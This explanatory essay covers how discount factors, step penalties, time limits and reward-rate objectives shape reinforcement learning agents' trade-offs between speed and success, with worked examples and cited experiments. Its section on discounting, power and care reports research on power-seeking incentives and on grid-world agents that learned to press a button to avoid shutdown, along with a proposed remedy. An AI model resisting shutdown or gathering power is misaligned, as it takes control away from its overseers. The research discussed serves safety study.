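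Ordinary discounting avoids this because each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, γ. With γ = 0.95, the later 110 is worth 104.5 at the earlier date, so the agent prefers it to the 100 however far off the two rewards are. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 99, so the agent always prefers the 100. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) makes the general point that, under ordinary discounting, the relative importance of two future periods does not change as the agent approaches them.

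Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment only if its later weights are its original weights multiplied by a constant. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. If the ratio between two weights changes, the agent will reverse some choice between rewards at those two times. Weights that depend on time since the start always meet the condition, because they never change. Weights that depend on delay from the present meet it only if every extra step of delay multiplies them by the same factor, as in ordinary discounting. The economist Robert Strotz had shown this for continuous time in 1955.

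An inconsistent agent can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe a reward that an agent can take only once, and that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as the agent waits. An agent that gives equal weight to the current step and the next, and none to anything later, always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and earns nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the reward at the third step. An agent that counts from the start and knows its life will end after ten steps takes it at the tenth.

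An agent can change its behaviour over time and still be following its original plan. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) treat the weight of a future reward as the probability that the task will still be running by then. If the agent does not know how high the risk of termination is, each moment the task continues is evidence that the risk is low, and the weights become hyperbolic. In one simulation, an agent decides whether to spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it for later interest. It spends at first, while the task might soon end, and invests later. Schultheis and colleagues call this a preference reversal, but they measure the weights from the start of the task, so the agent is carrying out its original plan. It needs a clock because the best action for the same bank balance changes with time.

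Moghimi and colleagues tested how consistency affects scores in 50 Atari games by comparing their method with one that Fedus and colleagues published in 2019. The older method learns values for several discount factors and mixes them in fixed proportions to approximate hyperbolic weights, which in effect restarts the count of time at every decision. The new method shifts the proportions as the game goes on, so that the weights keep counting time from the start, and it gives the agent the clock. It scored higher in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 18%.

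Part of this gain may come from seeing the clock. When Moghimi and colleagues also gave the older method the clock, the new method still won in 33 games, but the median improvement fell to 8%. Looking further ahead may also have helped, because the score counts early and late points equally. Hyperbolic weights counted from the start fall more slowly as time passes, so the agent looks further ahead late in a game. An agent that always used the largest discount factor lost to the new method in 36 games, but it had no clock, so this comparison does not show how much looking further ahead contributed.

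### Behaviour near a time limit

A deadline can change the best action even when all progress has the same weight. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but every further step in the trap gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this, but an agent without a clock can do no better than never jumping.

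In another of their tasks, a car waits in a queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking does so with probability 0.8, but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to adjust their risk-taking to the time and distance left. Agents without a clock each learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves, which varied with the random start of training.

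The arithmetic shows why the car should take more risk near the deadline. Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and that an overtaking attempt that neither succeeds nor causes a collision leaves it where it is. With two steps left and no discounting, waiting in the queue first and then overtaking if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking at once, and again if necessary, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the car should wait. With one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5, so the car should overtake.

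The car takes the risk on the last step because a collision earns 0, the same as running out of time. If the designer considers a collision worse than arriving late, the reward has to include that difference. In this example, a collision penalty above 3 would make waiting the better choice even on the last step.

A similar effect appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to move forward. Pardo and colleagues found that agents with a clock learned to throw themselves forward just before the time limit. This gained extra distance, but they would have fallen if the run had continued. The policy is the best one if the task really ends there, as a sprint does. If the designer wanted a robot that keeps hopping, the policy is fragile, because it scores well under training conditions but fails in a longer run.

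Often the time limit exists only to help training, since frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience. A learning algorithm usually values an action by adding its immediate reward to a discounted estimate of later rewards. At a true ending nothing follows, so the algorithm leaves out the estimate. Many programs also leave it out when they merely cut an episode short, which wrongly teaches the agent to expect no reward after that point. Pardo and colleagues recommend a different remedy for these training limits, which is to keep the estimate at the cut-off. With this change, a Hopper agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

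This correction removes a false deadline, but if the reward is divided by elapsed time, the agent still needs to know how much time has passed, even in a task that never ends.

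## Rewards that shrink the later a task is finished

Many tasks have one moment of success, such as reaching a goal or giving a correct answer. A designer can make that success worth less the later it comes, usually in one of three ways. Discounting multiplies its value by γ for every step. A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every step, whether or not the agent succeeds. A linear decline lowers the reward for success by equal amounts from the first step to the time limit.

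The opening section's quick plan (10 steps, 60% success) and careful plan (50 steps, 95% success) show how each form trades speed against success.

### The price of forty extra steps

With discounting, the expected return of a plan is p × γⁿ, where p is its probability of success and n its number of steps. The quick plan therefore wins when

0.60 × γ¹⁰ > 0.95 × γ⁵⁰

Dividing both sides by 0.95 × γ¹⁰ leaves 0.60/0.95 > γ⁴⁰. In general, the quick plan scores higher when its success probability divided by the careful plan's exceeds γ^(extra steps), where the extra steps are those the careful plan adds. Here the ratio is 0.632, so the quick plan scores higher when γ is below about 0.9886. At γ = 0.99 the careful plan scores higher, 0.575 to 0.543, but at γ = 0.98 the quick plan does, 0.490 to 0.346. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.98 therefore raises the agent's failure rate from 5% to 40%.

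With a fixed penalty of c per step, the expected return is p − cn. The careful plan raises the probability of success by 0.35 but takes 40 more steps, so the quick plan has the higher expected return when 40c exceeds 0.35, or c exceeds 0.00875.

The two forms differ most on hard tasks. Suppose both plans become ten times less likely to succeed, with probabilities of 6% and 9.5%. The ratio is still 0.632, so the discount factor at which the agent switches plans stays at 0.9886. With a fixed cost, the switch point falls to c = 0.000875. A cost of 0.008, which favoured the careful plan on the easier task, now gives the quick plan an expected return of −0.02 and the careful plan −0.305. If the agent can quit at once and receive 0, it will. Discounting the success never creates this incentive, because a failure earns 0 however long it takes, but this also means the agent has no incentive to abandon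 a hopeless attempt early.

A designer can also penalise only wasted steps. MiniHack's *Reward Function*, part of the documentation for a set of tasks based on the computer game NetHack, describes a default reward of 1 for reaching a staircase. The agent loses 0.01 on any step that doesn't advance the game's timer, such as walking into a wall, but ordinary steps carry no penalty unless the designer sets one. The default therefore discourages useless moves without lowering the reward for a longer, safer route.

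### How MiniGrid's time limit changes the choice

MiniGrid, the set of maze tasks, uses a linear decline. According to the Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms*, the documentation for one of these tasks, an agent that reaches the goal receives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

and an agent that fails receives 0. Immediate success would earn 1, and success on the last permitted step earns 0.1.

With a limit of 100 steps, the quick plan earns 0.60 × 0.91 = 0.546 on average and the careful plan 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.523, so the quick plan earns more. With a limit of 640 steps, the quick plan earns 0.592 and the careful plan 0.883. Only the limit has changed, and both plans fit easily within either one. The careful plan earns more once the limit exceeds about 107 steps.

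| Form of reward | Expected return | The quick plan wins when |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted success | p × γⁿ | γ is below 0.9886 |
| Fixed cost per step | p − cn | c is above 0.00875 |
| MiniGrid's linear decline | p × (1 − 0.9n/limit) | the limit is below about 107 steps |

A designer may choose the limit only to keep training runs short, without noticing that it also determines how much reward the agent loses for each extra step. Limits vary between papers. The *MiniGrid* experiments in *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) ended every episode after 100 steps, while Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, set a different limit for each mission. Some of their mazes contain lava, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. An agent in such a maze must choose between a short route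 and a safe one, and the limit affects which route earns more reward.

A linear decline also makes the agent hastier as the episode goes on. Suppose the limit is 200 steps. At the start, the careful plan has the higher expected reward, 0.736 against 0.573 for the quick plan. If the agent meets the same choice after 120 steps, the quick plan has the higher expected reward, 0.249 against 0.223, although both plans would still finish in time. Less reward remains by then, so 40 more steps remove a larger share of it. Discounting doesn't have this effect, because a 40-step delay always multiplies the value of success by the same γ⁴⁰.

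Many learning programs discount rewards by default, so an agent in MiniGrid may be penalised for time twice, once by the discount and once by the declining reward. The careful plan wins easily with only the declining reward and a limit of 640 steps, and it also wins with only a discount factor of γ = 0.99. With both penalties, the quick plan wins narrowly, 0.5350 to 0.5343. The programming library MushroomRL avoids the double penalty. Its *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.minigrid_env* resets every positive MiniGrid reward to 1, so only the discount factor accounts for time. The Farama Foundation's *Reward* describes web tasks, such as filling in forms, in which the time remaining scales any positive reward, and offers a setting that ignores this time penalty.

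In *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees*, Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer (2026) turned MiniGrid's decline into a fixed penalty of 0.9/limit per step. A successful agent loses the same total as before, but an agent that runs out of time now loses 0.9 instead of receiving 0. They made the change because their reward also included small penalties for failing parts of a task, such as carrying a key to a door. An agent could have avoided those penalties by doing nothing, but with the per-step penalty, doing nothing also lowers its reward.

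### When discounting puts success first

A designer who wants success first and speed second needs a γ close enough to 1. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues worked out what this requires in tasks that pay 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise (*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Their main case is a reasoning model answering a question, where each token counts as a step and an automatic checker decides whether the answer is correct.

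Let ε = 1 − γ. If the first step is undiscounted, a success at step n is worth (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, which is close to 1 − ε(n − 1) when ε is small. Averaged over many attempts, the return is approximately

p × (1 − ε(L − 1))

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of the successful attempts. As ε shrinks, the difference in p between two policies outweighs everything else, and length matters only if they succeed equally often. The error in the approximation is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε², where H is the maximum length of an attempt.

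For the careful plan, the approximation is close to the exact return when γ = 0.999 (0.903 against 0.905) but far too low when γ = 0.98 (0.019 against 0.353). MiniGrid's linear decline has almost the same form as the approximation, with 0.9/limit in place of ε, but it stays linear however long the plan is. A limit of 100 steps corresponds to γ = 0.991. Discounting at that rate favours the careful plan, whereas the linear decline favours the quick one, because over 50 steps it reduces the reward more than repeated multiplication by γ does.

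A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest return for every γ from some value up to but not including 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that in these tasks every Blackwell optimal policy has the highest possible probability of success and, among policies that share it, the shortest average successful attempt. The proof uses the expansion above. A policy that succeeded more often would have a higher return once ε was small enough, and one that succeeded equally often but faster would have a higher return because of the term with ε.

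They also show that a Blackwell optimal policy exists whenever the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. The difference between the returns of two policies is a polynomial in γ, so its sign can change only a finite number of times. Above the highest γ at which any pair changes order, the ranking stays fixed. The Blackwell discount factor is the lowest γ above which the set of best policies no longer changes. For the quick and careful plans, it is 0.9886.

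An example with three policies shows what happens below that value. The first two always succeed, in either three or four steps. The first takes four steps 20% of the time, and the second does so 80% of the time. The third takes two steps and succeeds 70% of the time.

| Policy | Probability of success | Average steps | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
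| First | 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.794 | 0.461 |
| Second | 1 | 3.8 | 1 | 0.745 | 0.372 |
| Third | 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.630 | 0.490 |

Without discounting, the two reliable policies tie. With γ = 0.9, discounting breaks the tie in favour of the faster one, as the designer would want. But the unreliable policy wins when γ is below 0.739, for example at 0.7.

Real tasks can need a γ much closer to 1. Suppose 400 more tokens of reasoning raise a model's accuracy from 90% to 91%. By the ratio rule, the longer reasoning earns more discounted reward on average only if γ is above 0.99997. Ayoub and colleagues derive a general bound on how close to 1 γ must be, but the gap it allows between γ and 1 shrinks extremely fast as the number of possible situations grows. For a language model, every sequence of tokens is a separate situation, so the bound is no practical help in choosing γ.

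They also describe a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting. Both put success first when the penalty for length is small enough, but discounting gives a model no incentive to shorten its wrong answers, because L includes only successful attempts. A per-token penalty applies to every answer, right or wrong.

### Shorter answers at the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues then trained four language models on mathematics problems, with and without discounting. In 12 comparisons, discounting shortened the average answer by 13% to 43%. Accuracy fell in three of them, by at most 1.2 percentage points. The table gives eight of the results.

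| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
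| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B gave answers that were 22% shorter with no loss of accuracy. Phi-4's gain of five percentage points on AIME 2025 is weaker evidence that short reasoning improves accuracy, because the competition has only 30 problems and the gain amounts to fewer than two of them.

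Accuracy stayed the same partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest answers. The results on separate test problems show that a suitable γ existed for these models and that its benefits carried over to new problems, but not that a γ chosen in advance would work. In a further experiment with Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ reliably shortened answers but could also reduce accuracy.

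If a model's policy changes too fast under discounting, it can collapse: the model learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason. To prevent this, Ayoub and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, and updated the copy at intervals so that the model could shorten its answers gradually.

They also discounted only the reward for a correct answer, leaving a separate reward for correct formatting undiscounted, and counted only the tokens in the reasoning. When they counted every token in the response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out markers that the checker needed, or shortened the answer by dropping zeros from long numbers.

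Finally, the discounted models got more attempts at each problem where necessary. Shorter answers contain fewer tokens to learn from, so with equal attempts a discounted model could do worse simply because it had less training data.

Other length penalties have reduced accuracy more. For example, the method in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) cut a model's tokens on GSM8K by up to 65% but lowered its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

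### Why a higher discount factor can make behaviour worse

Raising γ does not always move an agent towards better long-term behaviour. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple counterexample, which they call the hazard fork. An agent that goes left receives 10 at once, while one that goes right receives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ².

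Without discounting, going right earns nothing overall, so left is better. With γ below about 0.28, the agent goes left, but only because it gives too little weight to the 50. Between 0.28 and 0.72 it goes right, because it gives enough weight to the 50 but too little to the loss that follows. Above 0.72 it goes left again. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore makes the agent choose worse, even though it looks further ahead.

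In the second example, the agent can take 10 now or wait four steps for 200. The delayed reward is worth 200γ⁴ now, so the agent waits if γ is above about 0.47. Its choice switches only once as γ rises, because no hidden loss follows the reward of 200.

Samiei and colleagues also tested ten discount factors in MiniGrid mazes. They describe each by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks when giving rewards substantial weight. When the agent had to collect 40 small rewards from two clusters, horizons of 16 and 32 steps worked best. In a maze with one large goal and many patches of lava, the best range was 32 to 512 steps. In a third task, where a jackpot worth 36 points disappeared after a time limit but smaller rewards stayed available, the best horizon was 128 steps.

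The task with the disappearing jackpot needed a long horizon because of its deadline. An agent with a short horizon collects the small nearby rewards first and may arrive after the jackpot has gone. Steep discounting makes an agent favour early rewards, but does not by itself make it meet deadlines.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, found that discounting could slow an agent down even when speed was the only goal. Their agent controls a program that searches for a hidden string of n bits. In each round, the agent sets how many candidate strings the program tries. Its reward is the increase in correct bits minus the number of candidates tried. Every completed search from the same starting string gains the same total number of correct bits, so without discounting the fastest search has the highest return.

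The table gives the average run time per bit for strings of 300 bits, where lower is better. DDQN learns to predict the value of each action, and PPO adjusts the policy directly. A policy derived from mathematical theory takes 6.28, and the optimal policy takes 5.75.

| γ | DDQN | DDQN with an added cost per step | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 | 8.51 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 | 8.53 |
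| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 | 8.40 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 | 8.49 |

With the plain reward, DDQN did best without discounting. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the length of the searches. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but even a 100-bit search takes about 150 steps under a good policy. More than 64% of those steps come in the later part of the search, where the agent's choices matter most. Discounting gives these later steps much less weight when the agent makes its early choices.

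Adding a fixed penalty to every step encouraged DDQN to explore and changed its best discount factor to γ = 0.99. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that higher values of γ make the penalty too large for stable learning, because a constant penalty adds up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size over an endless future. That is 100 times for γ = 0.99 and 5,000 times for γ = 0.9998. Their measurements didn't confirm this explanation, since the network's updates settled at a similar size for every γ from 0.99 to 1. With the plain reward, PPO gained little from any choice of γ. A designer therefore can't choose γ from the length of the task alone, because the effect of γ also depends on the learning method and on other time penalties.

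### Discounting, power and care

Some safety researchers worry that capable agents will gather resources or resist shutdown because both help with many goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Some of their theorems apply when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

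Steep discounting weakens the incentive to gather resources if the benefit comes late. Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 10 now, or spend 100 steps gathering resources and then receive 100. Gathering has the higher discounted value only if 100 × γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 10, which requires a discount factor γ above 0.977. With γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth about 0.6, so the agent takes the 10.

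The same discounting removes the incentive to be careful. Suppose an agent that maintains a machine can accept a penalty of 1 for an inspection that prevents a breakdown 200 steps later. If the breakdown carries a penalty of 1,000, its discounted value with γ = 0.95 is only 0.035, so the agent skips the inspection. Discounting depends only on delay, so it weakens the incentive for patient work that the designer wants as much as for patient preparation that the designer fears. The case for steep discounting is stronger if people can check the agent's work before late harms occur, and weaker if the agent alone is responsible for preventing them.

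Discounting also doesn't stop an agent from resisting shutdown when resisting soon brings a larger reward. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach in four steps is worth 2, and with eight steps it can reach one worth 3. Agents with an ordinary reward and γ = 0.95 learned to press the button almost every time. Even if the agent collected the larger coin on the eighth step, it would be worth 3 × 0.95⁷ = 2.10, more than the smaller coin is worth on the first step.

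A shutdown timer is a stricter alternative. It gives the agent a goal that ends after a fixed period, so that the agent prefers to shut down then. Thornley and colleagues object that there may be no period that is both long enough for useful work and short enough for safety. Steep discounting has the same problem, because a horizon long enough for a complex project may also be long enough to make resisting shutdown worthwhile.

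One proposal separates an agent's incentive to finish early from its incentive to keep running. The agent plays the same grid world many times, and its reward for a run shrinks if it has often chosen that length of run before. It therefore does best by varying the length at random and collecting the most valuable coins it can within each length. Agents trained with this reward pressed the button that changes a run's length about half the time. They collected 90% of the coin value available for the lengths they chose, compared with 94% for ordinary agents. The coins' value was still discounted at γ = 0.95 per step, so the agents had a reason to work quickly within a run but no reason to prefer long runs to short ones.

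## Reward per unit of time as the objective

A discount factor or a step penalty needs a number, γ or c, which the designer has to choose. If an agent does the same kind of task again and again, the designer can instead maximise the reward rate, written ρ (rho). It is the expected reward of an episode divided by its expected duration:

ρ = E[reward] / E[duration]

The quick plan succeeds 60% of the time and takes 10 steps, so its rate is 0.60/10 = 0.060 successes per step. The careful plan succeeds 95% of the time but takes 50 steps, so its rate is 0.95/50 = 0.019. In 1,000 steps, an agent can make 100 quick attempts and succeed about 60 times, or make 20 careful attempts and succeed about 19 times.

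Neely (2010), in *Dynamic Optimization and Learning for Renewal Systems*, explains why the ratio of expected reward to expected duration measures long-run performance. Over many episodes, the reward per unit of time is the total reward divided by the total time. Dividing both totals by the number of episodes gives the average reward over the average duration, and both averages approach their expected values as the number of episodes grows. The argument assumes that every episode starts afresh, unaffected by earlier ones.

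In *Optimal Nudging*, Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson (2015) give an example in which measuring reward per move reverses the ranking of two strategies. A win earns $1 and a loss costs $1. The first strategy always wins, in 100 moves, while the second wins 60% of its games and takes 10 moves on average. In a single game the first is better, earning $1 against an expected $0.20. Over a long series of games, the first earns $0.01 per move and the second $0.02. The penalty for losing affects such comparisons. If the quick and careful plans also lost 1 for each failure, their rates would be 0.020 and 0.018, almost a tie.

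### Dinkelbach's method

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, and a ratio of two averages is not a sum. Dinkelbach (1967), in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, gave a method that replaces the ratio with a series of simpler problems:

1. Guess a rate ρ.
2. Find the policy with the highest score, where the score is expected reward − ρ × expected duration.
3. Set ρ to that policy's own reward rate, and repeat until ρ stops changing.

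For the quick and careful plans, starting from a guess of 0, the method takes three rounds.

| ρ | Score of quick plan | Score of careful plan | Better plan | Its reward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Careful | 0.019 |
| 0.019 | 0.41 | 0 | Quick | 0.060 |
| 0.060 | 0 | −2.05 | Quick | 0.060 |

The method works because a policy's score is positive exactly when its reward rate is above the guess, ρ. If the best score is positive, ρ was too low, and the rate of the policy with that score is a better guess. If the best score is zero, no policy has a higher rate than ρ, so the search ends.

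Isbell and Marlow had used the same procedure in 1956 for ratios of linear functions. *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) describes it as a form of Newton's method, which finds where a curve reaches zero by following its slope. Here the curve is the best score as a function of ρ, and its slope is minus the duration of the best-scoring policy. Schaible (1976) showed in *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* that the method converges superlinearly, meaning the error shrinks by a larger factor at each step.

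In a task with many actions, finding the best policy for a given ρ is an ordinary undiscounted learning problem in which ρ times each action's duration is subtracted from its reward. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) solves that problem with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a situation to the values of those that can follow it. Uribe Muriel and colleagues allow any standard learning method to be used, but they choose the next ρ differently, to narrow the range that could contain the best rate. The number of problems they need to solve grows at most logarithmically with the desired precision.

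A learning agent can only estimate the rate imperfectly from experience. Tian and Yang, who train language-model agents on this objective, prove a bound on the effect of these errors for tasks in which each decision is independent of the others. If every new estimate is within a factor of 1.1 of the winning policy's true rate, and the longest action takes five times as long as the shortest, the estimates end up between about 55% and 110% of the best possible rate. The lower limit drops if durations vary more, so an agent whose actions take anything from a second to an hour needs much better estimates for the same guarantee.

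### The price of time

The rate ρ is the average reward the agent gives up for each step it spends on the current task instead of the next one. When ρ is 0.060 per step, the agent gives up 2.4 in reward by taking the careful plan's 40 extra steps, which raise the expected reward by only 0.35.

With a fixed step penalty, the quick plan won once the penalty exceeded 0.00875. Using the reward rate as the objective sets the penalty at 0.060, almost seven times as high. This penalty also adjusts to the difficulty of the task. If both plans become ten times less likely to succeed, their reward rates fall to 0.006 and 0.0019, so the penalty falls to a tenth and the ranking stays the same. A fixed penalty of 0.008 favoured the careful plan on the easier task and the quick plan on the harder one.

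Maximising reward per unit of time can also make an agent more selective. In a queueing task used by Uribe Muriel and colleagues, an agent controls access to ten servers. At each step it accepts or rejects one customer, who pays 8 with probability 0.4, or 4, 2 or 1 with probability 0.2 each. Each accepted customer occupies a server, which becomes free with probability 0.06 per step. On average, at most 0.6 servers become free per step and a customer pays 4.6, so an agent that accepts every customer it can will earn at most 2.76 per step. The best policy earns about 3.28 because it rejects some low-paying customers to keep servers free for those who pay more.

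Training an agent to maximise reward per unit of time makes sense only if the agent can use the time it saves, which assumes that more work is always waiting. If a new task arrives only every 50 steps, the quick plan finishes early and then waits for 40 steps. Both plans get one attempt per 50 steps, and the careful plan earns more reward per step, 0.019 against 0.012.

### Counting the time lost to failure

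So far a failed attempt has cost only the steps the agent spent on it. Suppose each failure also takes c steps to repair before the next attempt can begin. The quick plan fails 40% of the time, so its average duration rises to 10 + 0.4c. The careful plan's rises to 50 + 0.05c. The careful plan has the higher rate when

0.95 / (50 + 0.05c) > 0.60 / (10 + 0.4c)

which simplifies to 0.35c > 20.5, or c above about 59 steps.

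| Repair time per failure | Rate of quick plan | Rate of careful plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| 20 steps | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 59 steps | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 100 steps | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| 500 steps | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The average time per success is the reciprocal of the rate. With a repair time of 100 steps, it is about 83 steps for the quick plan and 58 for the careful one.

The ranking therefore depends on whether the designer counts the time lost to failure. If the agent's clock stops when its attempt ends, the measured rate of the quick plan is still 0.060 even if a person then spends the afternoon restoring a database. Training on that rate would teach the agent to save its own time even when doing so wastes the person's.

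Some failures cannot be repaired. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone permanently wrecks the robot on one trip in a hundred. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80. Per step, the direct route looks even better, at 8.9 points against 4.0.

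But a destroyed robot earns nothing more, so the long-run rate of the direct route is zero. Dividing the average reward of a trip by its average duration gives the wrong answer because it assumes that another trip always follows. On average, a robot on the direct route earns 8,910 points before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route earns that much in about 2,230 steps. If the owner can buy a new robot, destruction is equivalent to a failure with a long repair time, and the safe route has the higher rate if the replacement takes more than about 1,230 steps to arrive.

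### Two ways to average a rate

A designer can average rates in two ways, which give different results when durations vary. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1, always after 2 seconds. Another gives a reward of 1 after either 1 second or 5 seconds, with equal probability.

| Option | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 seconds | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 1 or 5 seconds | 1/3 = 0.33 | (1/1 + 1/5)/2 = 0.60 |

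An agent that always takes the sure delay collects 100 rewards in 200 seconds, while one that always takes the variable delay needs about 300 seconds. The ratio of averages therefore ranks the options correctly for the long run. The average of ratios overrates the variable delay because it weights the short and long waits equally, although the agent spends five times as long in the long one.

Designers can adopt the average of ratios as the objective without meaning to. If they divide each episode's reward by the episode's duration and use the result as the return, the learning algorithm, which maximises expected return, will maximise the average of ratios.

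That return also ignores the time lost to failure, because a failed episode has a reward of 0, and 0 divided by any duration is 0. Even if the designer adds 1,000 steps of repair to every failed episode, the quick plan still averages 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.060 and the careful plan 0.95 × 1/50 = 0.019. The quick plan therefore scores higher however long repairs take. To avoid this, the designer has to divide the total reward over many episodes by their total duration.

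A few very short episodes can dominate an average of ratios. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), in *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, illustrate this with twelve food items of random size, each taking a random time to obtain. The total food divided by the total time is 0.90. The average of the twelve separate rates is 3.29, mainly because one item took only 0.30 units of time and so had a rate of about 20. Pooling the items in pairs before dividing lowers the average to 1.22.

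In *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) propose instead that agents average the reward rates of their actions in a way similar to the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The harmonic mean gives the average speed of a car that covers a distance at 20 km/h and then the same distance at 40 km/h. The average is 26.7 km/h, not 30, because the car spends twice as long at the lower speed. For positive rewards, Shtossel and colleagues prove that the harmonic mean equals the ratio of averages only if the size of a reward is uncorrelated with the time taken per unit of reward.

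When the ratio of averages and the harmonic mean differ, only the ratio of averages equals total reward divided by total time. If a car drives for one hour at 20 km/h and one hour at 40 km/h, it covers 60 km in two hours, so its average speed is 30 km/h, but the harmonic mean of the two speeds is 26.7 km/h. The harmonic mean is also undefined when a reward is zero, so Shtossel and colleagues modify it to count each unrewarded action as a rate of 0. A long failure then lowers the average no more than a short one. They object more convincingly that an average over an agent's whole history adapts slowly when conditions change. But an agent can fix that by giving recent rewards and durations more weight before dividing average reward by average duration.

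### Which average starlings use

Biologists have often assumed that foraging animals maximise the ratio of averages, because an animal that gets more food in the same time has more energy and more time for everything else. Bateson and Kacelnik tested the assumption on six wild-caught starlings.

Each bird chose between two coloured keys. One key, the standard, delivered five units of food after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability. The other delivered five units after a single delay. A computer shortened this delay by one second if the bird chose the standard twice in a row, and lengthened it by one second if the bird chose the other key twice in a row. The delay should settle where the bird values both keys equally. Before each pair of choices, the bird had eight trials with only one key lit, four per key, to learn what each offered.

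The predicted settling point depends on the theory and on which parts of a trial the bird takes into account. Each trial ended with a 40-second wait after the food.

| What the bird maximises | Time it counts | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of averages | Whole trial, or any part that includes the delay | 31.5 seconds |
| Average of ratios | Whole trial | 20.65 seconds |
| Average of ratios | Delay and feeding | 8.46 seconds |
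| Average of ratios | Delay only | 4.80 seconds |

The delay settled at an average of 5.61 seconds, which differed significantly from every prediction except 4.80 seconds. Bateson and Kacelnik then fixed the delay at each bird's settling point and offered about 360 more choices. The birds picked the standard between 42% and 58% of the time, which suggests that they valued the two keys about equally. The procedure itself showed little bias, since the adjusted delay settled at 21.8 seconds when the standard was a fixed delay of 20 seconds.

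In another experiment, the computer adjusted the amount of food instead. The standard key delivered two units after 5 or 20 seconds, and the other key delivered an adjustable amount after 20 seconds. The adjustable amount settled at 4.25 units. The average of ratios predicted 5.00 units if the birds counted only the delay, and 4.64 if they also counted feeding time. Neither prediction differed significantly from the result. The ratio of averages predicted at most 3.20 units.

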